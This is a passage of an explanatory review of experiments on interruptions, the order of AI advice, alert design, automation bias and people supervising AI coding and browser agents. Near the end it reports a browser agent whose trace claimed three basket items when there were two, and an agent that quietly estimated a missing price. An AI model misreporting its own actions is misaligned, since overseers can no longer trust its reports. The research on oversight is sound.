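She presses the key 550 milliseconds after the letter appears. She would have needed only 350 without the tone, so she has lost 200 milliseconds waiting. In general,

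wait = time to perceive the first signal + time to select the first response − interval between the signals − time to perceive the second signal,

or zero if the result is negative. With these durations, each extra millisecond between the signals shortens the wait by a millisecond, until it disappears at an interval of 250.

Another task can slow even a practised action such as braking. In a 2006 simulator study by Jonathan Levy, Harold Pashler and Erwin Boer, people braked more slowly when the brake lights of the car ahead came on soon after the signal for another simple task. A delay of a fifth of a second matters at motorway speed, but someone approving an agent's command loses far more time by leaving her other work and finding her place again.

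### Breaking into other work

Researchers who study interruptions measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the original task. In a 2003 experiment, Gregory Trafton, Erik Altmann and colleagues interrupted people who were working on a complex computer task. Some people had eight seconds' notice, which they used to prepare, for instance by rehearsing what they had been about to do. They resumed more quickly than people who had no notice, though the people without notice resumed faster as they got more practice.

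Interruptions of only a few seconds can also cause mistakes, and an approval click can easily take that long. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick reported in 2014 that interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place in a fixed sequence of steps, and that interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

In a 2006 experiment, Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan compared interruptions in the middle of a task with interruptions between tasks. People interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer to finish their main tasks, made twice as many errors and were more annoyed.

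For a 2007 field study, Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people at work for two weeks. When an e-mail or message alert led someone to switch tasks, they spent an average of nearly ten minutes on the diversion, then another ten to fifteen minutes before returning to focused work on the original task. The alerts may not have caused all of this delay, because people chose which alerts to answer and may have been more likely to answer when they were ready for a break. They also looked at other things once they were away from their work.

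These are all harms to the interrupted work. How well the supervisor handles the alert itself matters more for oversight, but fewer studies have measured it. In a 2016 study, Jeffrey Jenkins, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that people disregarded computer security messages more often when the messages arrived during another task. A developer who is asked for approval while writing a sentence might therefore approve too quickly as well as lose her place.

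Holding every alert until a natural break is not always safe, because the harm may grow in the meantime. In 1999, Horvitz and two co-workers proposed weighing the cost of interrupting against the cost of delay. In its simplest form, such a rule says to hold an alert when

extra cost of interrupting now > probability that the alert is true × loss per minute of delay × minutes until the break.

Suppose interrupting the developer now would take three more minutes of her time than interrupting her at a break five minutes away, and 16% of her alerts are true. Holding the alert is then better if each minute of delay on a real problem would add less than about four minutes of repair work. This favors holding an alert about an untidy function, but not one about wrong e-mails going out in bulk.

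Approval requests are easier to delay, because the agent has not yet taken the action. As long as nothing else is going wrong, the delay only leaves the agent idle. The formula also assumes that the software can tell when a break is coming, which is easier when someone closes a document than when they pause to think.

### Advice before or after a judgement

A supervisor may see the AI's opinion as soon as she turns to a case or only after giving her own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. A red triangle marked any finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

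Participants who saw the output immediately reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% in the other group. Comparing results just above and just below the 60% threshold shows the triangle's influence more clearly, because the AI's confidence was almost the same on both sides.

| AI confidence | Triangle shown | Reported, AI output first | Reported, own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|
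| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

At the threshold, the rate rose by 28 percentage points in the group that saw the AI's output first and by 15 in the other group. Radiologists who saw the triangle early apparently gave it more weight than the small change in confidence justified. The order made little difference for findings that need immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those X-rays more thoroughly.

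Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output hardly used it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They missed a chance to be more accurate, because the AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its output before diagnosing and 90% for those who saw it afterwards.

The best order depends on how often the AI is right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the two groups' accuracy was as follows:

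| | AI output first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If all errors are equally bad, then by these figures it is better to show the AI's output first whenever it is right more than two-thirds of the time, though the estimates are too uncertain to make that threshold precise. But a supervisor is there mainly to catch the AI's errors, and missing one may do far more harm than overruling sound advice.

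The two orders took about the same time, roughly three minutes per image on average. This suggests that judging first may not slow supervisors down, but with 19 people whose speeds varied widely, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment with lay people in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice and another that found no effect of order.

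In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading an AI summary and other users' reviews. The summary influenced ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Taste in products has no correct answer, so the study shows how order affects influence, but not whether it affects error detection.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice. On average, they then moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether this made theirs better or worse, and the AI's influence appeared stronger under time stress. Judging first therefore does not reliably keep experts from being swayed by the AI. The contrast with the radiologists may be partly due to the type of answer, since a person can adjust a number partway but has to call a finding present or absent.

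A judgement the developer makes before seeing the agent's advice is most useful as a second opinion whose errors are less correlated with the agent's. She benefits only if she looks again when the two disagree. If she always keeps her first answer or always adopts the agent's, only one of the two judgements affects the result.

### Spoken alerts about four drones

A spoken alert takes time to deliver, and a long one can delay the next. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 volunteers monitored four delivery drones in a simulation called DroneWorld. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, six for each drone, including battery level, altitude and wind speed. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four numbers became critical, and the volunteers had to click on them. No colours or flashes marked the problems, so the volunteers had to read the numbers or listen to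 a voice assistant.

Before each scene, a briefing described either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. For 56 people, the assistant then announced each problem in full, in the order they appeared, as in "drone 3, battery low". Once it used up its speaking time, it could only beep. The other 58 people had a planner that took the briefing into account when choosing which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail.

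The planner scores a possible message roughly as

score = ln(probability that the listener identifies the right problem) − cost of the speaking time.

Suppose "battery low" could refer to any of the four drones, and naming the drone lowers a message's score by 0.5. A listener with no briefing has a one-in-four chance of picking the right drone, so the short message scores −1.39 and the full one −0.5. If the briefing has made her 85% sure that it will be drone 3, the short message scores −0.16 and is the better choice. The planner applies this reasoning to a series of alerts, since each one delays those after it.

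| | Full descriptions | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a 75% briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems caught after a 30% briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Unbriefed problems that the assistant announced | 38.3% | 94.1% |

After the thinner briefing, people with the planner also responded about half a second sooner. After the fuller briefing, the differences in detection and speed could both be due to chance. The group with the planner also told real problems from harmless readings more accurately, so they did not do better merely by clicking more.

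People understood the shortened alerts well. They found a problem that the alert could refer to 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the planner's full alerts. Short alerts took 1.7 seconds to speak, and full alerts took 2.8 seconds. After a short alert ended, listeners needed about 0.6 seconds longer to work out what it meant, but they still clicked about half a second sooner when timed from the start of the alert.

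The largest gap was for problems that appeared late in a scene. The full-description assistant had run out of speaking time by then, so it announced none of them, and its listeners caught 47.3%. The planner announced 83.2%, and its listeners caught 89.5%.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gain to shortening alone, because the planner also chose which problems to mention and when. An assistant that described problems in full but skipped those in the briefing might have achieved much of the gain. The planner also had the exact contents of each briefing, which it would lack at work. If an assistant wrongly assumes that the developer remembers which job is at risk, she may match "payment check failed" to the wrong job. The alert would be true but have the same effect as one that gave the wrong location.

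Every alert in DroneWorld was truthful, so the experiment cannot show how well people resist false ones. It measures what they miss when long or redundant alerts use up the available time. People might be worse at resisting false alerts when they are short, because listeners fill in missing details with what they already expect.

None of these experiments varied both the validity and the timing of alerts for people supervising AI agents. The 2006 study by Abe and Richardson comes closest, but its participants were driving the car themselves. Validity and timing are hard to separate in ordinary use because earlier alerts usually bring more false alarms. An experimenter could separate them by planting faults in an agent's work and giving different groups early or late alerts, with the same share of true alerts. The experimenter could then repeat the comparison with a different share.

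## Experiments on following wrong advice

Most cues and alarms in the earlier experiments directed people's attention to a place or a moment. An aid can also recommend an action or give a diagnosis, like the alert that attributed the developer's failed payment to a slow network.

### A false engine fire

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers published an experiment in which pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights with automation that sometimes failed to report an event and sometimes reported one wrongly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of this research, describes a false engine-fire message on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine because of the message.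 Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine did not meet their own standard. Doing so could be a sensible precaution, because a real fire may do far more harm, but the pilots did not justify it that way.

Some participants who followed wrong advice may have believed that they had checked it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A developer who recalls reading the payment code before approving a retry could be making the same mistake, so a log of the files she opened is better evidence than her memory.

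Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this was a post hoc finding, and it may just mean that careful people feel more accountable.

### Students with and without an aid

The pilots' responses to the false fire do not show how they would have done without the alerting system. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students with and without such a system in a simpler flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

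Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

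There were 100 events. The aid gave the right directive for 88, gave none for 6, and gave a wrong one for another 6.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right directive (88 events): correct responses | 94% | 82% |
| No directive (6 events): events noticed | 59% | 97% |
| Wrong directive (6 events): correct responses | 35% | nearly 100% |
| Correct responses out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

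The students with the aid therefore missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 65% of the wrong directives (commission errors). The unaided figure for the wrong directives comes from subtracting the other results from the total. The 97% looks high beside the 82% because any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it. The same scoring applied to both groups, so this does not affect the comparison between them.

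On these figures, people without the aid outperformed people with it only on the 12 events the aid got wrong, though the 1999 paper's abstract states the result without that limit. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 did nearly twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which could easily be the case in a real cockpit.

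On average, the students thought about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when 94% were, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. By the rule in Schuler's simplest illustration, which is to follow alarms blindly when more than 75% are true, they had good reason not to check at all. But their failure to check still counts against them because checking was so easy. The gauges were on the same screen and were never wrong.

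People who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). So did people who believed that the aid made them more accurate (0.59), which on average it did. They answered these questions at the end, so their beliefs may have resulted from how they had used the aid.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring and also did multiplication problems. On average, crews of both kinds missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong directives, and pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Two people who each missed 31% of the events independently would together miss only about 10%, so the members of a pair evidently did not detect events independently, perhaps because both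 waited for the aid or because the co-pilots were busy with the multiplication problems.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported an experiment with 27 radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and was shown a suggested grade for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

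| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, without using an AI, and presented them as the output of a new product. This matters little for how people respond to a suggestion they think comes from an AI, but the wrong suggestions may have been easier to spot, or more plausible, than a real system's mistakes.

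The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, a rate Sánchez considers far higher than that of systems in clinical use. A real system would mislead radiologists less often, but each wrong suggestion might mislead them more, as Maltz and Shinar found with cues. The readings also had no consequences for patients.

Correct suggestions probably raised the radiologists' accuracy above what they would have achieved alone, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm done by wrong advice. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would grade 60% of these mammograms correctly without help, correct advice adds about 20 percentage points and wrong advice takes away about 40.

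### What a fair comparison needs

Following advice can improve accuracy on average even if the advice is sometimes wrong. To find out whether it does, a study has to measure how people do on the same cases with right advice, with wrong advice and with none. As with Posner's cues, the net effect is the gain from right advice minus the loss from wrong advice, each measured against unaided accuracy and weighted by how often it occurs. In the student experiment, right directives raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, while missing or wrong ones lowered it by about 52 on average. Directives were missing or wrong for 12% of events, so the aid raised overall accuracy by 5 points. The gain and loss would have cancelled out at about 20%, if the students had treated the aid the same way.

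The cases have to be the same because those that an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. Experimenters can match the cases to isolate the influence of the advice, as Müller and colleagues did with their chocolate bars. Matching does not show how a particular AI will affect its users, however, because real errors fall on particular kinds of case. The shop would therefore also need to test its developers on mistakes that its own agent has made.

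| Experiment | Unaided comparison | Right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students in simulated flights | Yes | Both |
| Radiologists grading mammograms | No | Both |
| Breast-screening readers | Yes | The reported loss is on cancers the AI missed |
| Nurses and nursing students | Yes | Both |
| Physicians using a language model | No | Both |
| Teachers marking an essay | No | Two opposite scores for one essay |
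| Pathology experts | Yes, two weeks earlier | Both |

In the breast-screening experiment, which Sánchez also describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. This comparison uses the right baseline for measuring omission errors, which is how readers perform without the AI. However, ten readers is a very small sample, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

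*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of a larger experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant rated their concern about 10 past intensive-care patients on a scale from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. The researchers measured performance by how much more concern participants showed for the emergencies than for the other patients.

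Performance was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On such a measure, a fall of 100% would mean that people were no more worried about the emergency patients than about the others, and a larger fall would mean that they were more worried about the others. Adding the highlighted notes to the prediction made no significant difference, although people could have used the data in the notes to question it. The notes alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

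With gains and losses of this size, a system whose predictions were all either very good or very bad would need to be right roughly 60% to 70% of the time to break even. Real predictions mostly fall in between. People did badly with misleading predictions even on routine cases that nurses handled easily alone, so a hospital could not rely on its nurses to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses.

### Faulty diagnoses and suspicious essays

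Advice from a language model usually comes with reasons, so it resembles an AI agent's messages more closely than a grade or a percentage does. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group received the model's normal suggestions, while the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions for three of the cases. The physicians who could see the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

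The trial had no control group without access to the model, so it is unclear whether faulty suggestions made physicians do worse than they would have alone or only deprived them of the help the other group got. Consulting the model was voluntary, so the group assigned faulty suggestions may also include physicians who never read one.

People also fail to follow correct advice. In another trial in the same review, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Researchers can detect this failure only if they also count the correct advice that people reject, as Wright and colleagues did with RoboLeader.

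Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, tested how teachers respond to a score they can hardly verify. They gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper about online education, with a made-up report from an AI-text detector. The report gave the AI-written share as 7% for one group and 87% for the other. For half of each group, it also marked four rather formulaic sentences in red for manual review.

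Teachers who saw a figure of 87% thought the paper more likely to be AI-written and gave it lower marks. They also rated its originality, language and logical structure lower. The highlighting affected the language ratings and how inclined teachers were to intervene, for instance by asking the student to revise the paper or explain how it was written. On several ratings, the effect of the percentage also depended on the highlighting.

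A teacher who believes that a program wrote an essay has a reason to think less of its originality, but not of its logic, which is the same whoever wrote it. The score therefore influenced judgements on which it had no bearing. A developer who sees a security warning on a change might likewise think that unrelated parts of the change are badly written. No teacher marked the paper without a report, so the experiment cannot show whether the 87% score lowered the marks or the 7% score raised them.

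### When moving towards the advice is reasonable

The 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system whose estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and considerably off on the rest.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for a common kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 judgements, an expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

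The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). The denominator includes images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the share of correct first answers that experts abandoned when the AI was wrong must be higher than 7%. But people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes change a correct answer to an incorrect one without any advice. A control group that made both estimates unaided would show how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

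There were 19 harmful changes under the time pressure of the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such widely varying errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that pressure increased the AI's influence in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

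The paper calls the experts' movement towards the AI "anchoring bias", but moving about halfway can be the best policy. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI's estimate a weight of

(person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²].

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the AI's estimate warrants a weight of one half. If the AI's typical error is twice the person's, that weight falls to one fifth. The experts gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates but never disregarded them. An experiment would show a bias only if people gave the AI more weight than was warranted by what they could have known about its accuracy at the time.

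A developer can rarely compromise between her own judgment and the agent's. She can move her estimate of a job's cost halfway towards the agent's, but she has to either approve or refuse a refund.

### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

Advice can also change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured sensitivity and criterion separately, which few of the other experiments on advice have done. Their 290 participants, all members of the British public, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead.

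One group had no help. Three others received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group had the tools but no recommendation. The recommendations were right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ significantly in their response criterion.

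| Help given | Change in criterion compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools | −0.21 |
| Tools without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before answering that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Those given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold for evidence between the ten practice trials and the ten test trials. People using tools without a recommendation kept about the same threshold but took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

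Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and so assume that the unaided threshold was better. That threshold was very cautious, with a criterion of 1.16. Suppose that sensitivity is 1 and that half of the sets contain the theme. A person with a criterion of 1.16 would then find 25% of the themes and falsely report a theme in 5% of the other sets. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%, and more answers would be correct overall. The lower threshold would be worse only if a false report did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a missed theme. That might well be the case in the forensic work that inspired the task, where a false match can implicate an innocent person.

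The results also give one average criterion for each group. They do not show how often a wrong recommendation changed someone's answer, or whether people were as easily persuaded that a theme was absent.

When a supervisor has a lower threshold for saying "yes", meaning she needs less evidence, the errors that increase depend on the question. If a supervising developer has to decide whether a change is sound and the agent recommends approval, she will let through more faults. If she has to decide whether a flagged change is faulty, she will raise more false alarms. An employer who tracked only the share of correct decisions could miss either increase.

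### Does expertise protect?

Experience partly protected the radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. The very experienced ones were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. When the AI's suggestion was correct, the accuracy of the three experience groups was within three percentage points, so a hospital that compared its radiologists only on those cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered.

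Experienced people may resist wrong advice because they recognise it as wrong, or because they give less weight to all advice, in which case they also reject good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, which used four bands of experience, each higher band was associated with 0.06 less influence from the AI on the scale from 0 to 1. The measure combines right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether more experienced participants were better at telling them apart. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also followed the AI slightly less.

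In AI Frontiers, the researchers who ran the nursing experiment write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will benefit from AI or recover from its mistakes. Their experiment provides little evidence about long experience, since nearly all the participants were students. The false engine fire experiment is more informative, because the pilots were professionals and almost all of them followed the message even though they had other indicators available.

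Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the lower threshold. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the word task. This knowledge raised sensitivity but did not affect the criterion, so their average threshold was about the same as other people's. The paper does not report how far a recommendation shifted the threshold in each group, so it does not show that both were equally susceptible.

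Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, which suggests that wrong advice from a machine is not necessarily harder to resist than wrong advice from a person. Experts who are used to deferring to colleagues may extend the habit to AI.

A supervisor seems most likely to catch wrong advice when she knows the answer to the particular question well enough to notice a conflict, and then has a quick way to settle it. An excellent programmer may still accept an agent's claim that a payment provider allows two identical requests if she has never worked with that provider. A colleague in accounts who cannot read the code might spot the problem at once from the two entries on a customer's statement.

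## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

In most experiments on wrong advice, people judged one suggestion at a time. But an AI agent delivers a whole piece of work, sometimes with a note that it passed a check, and the supervisor has to decide which parts need a closer look. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people do this. The experiments are small, and better agents will soon replace the ones tested, so the findings about how checking fails will probably stay useful longer than the exact percentages.

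### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the developer's refund job. In it, 36 people wrote small Python functions with the help of a coding agent. Participants read a task brief and asked the agent for code. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in. They were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

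The researchers controlled what the agent's first attempt looked like:

| Condition | Agent's code | Automatic checks | What the signal amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass | True all-clear |
| Silent defect | Faulty | Pass | False all-clear |
| Visible failure | Faulty | Fail, with a comment exposing the problem | True alarm |

In each of two rounds, each person did three tasks, one from each condition. The silent defects broke requirements that the checks did not test.

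| Task | Silent defect | People who found and fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
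| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They missed most of the defects across both rounds even though they had no second task to distract them, unlike the people who overlooked failed gauges in the 1993 experiment.

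Telling participants that the checks were incomplete did not protect them, because the warning did not identify which requirements might be untested. Participants also had to pass the checks to move on, so a pass signaled both that the code worked and that they could stop. One participant said that when the examples and the checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

The comparison with visible failures is less informative than it looks, because participants had to fix any failure the checks exposed before they could hand in the code, and the comment described what was wrong. The developer's alerts seldom both require a fix and describe the problem.

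About half of the agent's first attempts that passed the checks were still defective, since silent defects were as common as correct solutions. A participant who knew this would have had good reason to keep looking. The developer's green ticks are presumably right much more often, so she has less reason to look, and because of the low-prevalence effect she may also miss a larger share of defects when she does.

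### Where the checking broke down

Few of these misses came from people who simply trusted the tick. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did something beyond the required check. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs, the participants' messages to the agent and their test runs to trace how far each attempt got. The 43 unresolved defects divide as follows:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
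|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |

The charges task shows how these tests differ. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal that the code ignores refunds. Testing a cancelled charge is more relevant because the brief mentions cancellations, but the code handles those correctly. A charge followed by an equal refund should leave a total of zero. The faulty code leaves the full charge, and a person who runs this test still has to notice that the total is wrong.

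Participants examined a relevant risk in 40 of the 71 tasks, produced revealing evidence in 35 of those, recognised the defect in 30 and resolved it in 26. (Two more people fixed the defect without a targeted test.) As a chain of conditional probabilities, this is

56% × 88% × 86% × 87% ≈ 37%.

Participants did worst by far at the first step, examining a relevant risk. If everyone had done this and the later steps had succeeded at the same rates, participants would have resolved about 65% of the defects. That estimate is probably optimistic, because people who do not know what to test may also be worse at interpreting the result.

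Some participants let the agent decide what to check. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Agent-written tests can work if the person knows what they cover, but the agent may misread a requirement the same way in both the tests and the code. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

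Participants did better in the second round because their checks were more effective. They went beyond the required check in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions actually performed. One said that this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Everyone got this feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. Developers rarely get such prompt and complete feedback, so the first-round figure of 28% may be the better guide to their situation.

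Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence after a miss

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they had missed the defect.

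| | Average confidence, defect resolved | Average confidence, defect unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |

These participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether the code was sound. On the class-times task, which 11 of 12 people failed, average confidence was 4.08. People's confidence barely changed after they learned that some of their first solutions had failed, although learning this seems to have changed how they tested.

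Poor judgement only partly explains the similar ratings. Someone who has just repaired a silent defect has good evidence, which someone who found nothing lacks, that the agent makes mistakes, and may reasonably wonder whether there are others. Finding an error can therefore lower a careful person's confidence in work that is now correct.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had resolved a defect. Sixteen people resolved one of their silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were not useful for comparing different people, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not generally check more. Even one person's ratings may partly reflect the outcome, since people gave them after they had either found and fixed a bug or failed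 to.

The same caution applies to time. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair. Tasks that took longer did not always have higher success rates. People spent 8.7 minutes on the class times task, where almost everyone failed, and 6.1 minutes on the charges task, where most succeeded. If an employer made developers spend longer on each review, they could easily use the extra time to rerun the same example.

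Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of good oversight. Participants who resolved a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, versus 43% for those who did not), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that rated supervisors by how much they typed could therefore rate the better ones lower. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

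### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, some AI users said that an obvious mistake made them start checking properly. The order of the tasks allowed a test of this, comparing silent defects that came soon after a visible failure with other silent defects.

| Position of the silent defect within its round | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 39% |
| After the visible failure | 40% |
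| Directly after it | 12 of 24 |
| After it, with a correct task in between | 1 of 11 |

Overall, a visible failure made no difference. The last two rows suggest that it helped with the very next task and that one correct task was enough to undo the effect. The difference between the two rows is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the 1 of 11 comes from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

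There are further reasons for doubt. If people's vigilance had simply worn off, the last group should have returned to something like the 39% of those who had not yet met a failure in that round. Instead they did far worse, at 9%. A correct task might make people more trusting than they were to begin with, but it is at least as likely that these six people were weak at finding defects or unlucky. (The two subgroups also add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the published figures seems to be off by one case.)

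The 39% is also an imperfect baseline. Participants met the conditions in the same order in both rounds, so half of the "before" cases came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. A larger experiment is needed to show whether a visible error makes developers more careful, and for how long. It would have to randomize the gap between the visible failure and the silent defect, and use the same tasks in every position.

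### Missing small errors in long traces

Agents that use a web browser usually display a trace, a running record of what they did and why, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was part of Magentic-UI, a system that lets users edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

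In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the final results were wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

The errors were small steps in long records. In six attempts at the aquarium job, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two people spotted this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. In the pizza job, according to the trace, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this,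 but the basket held two.

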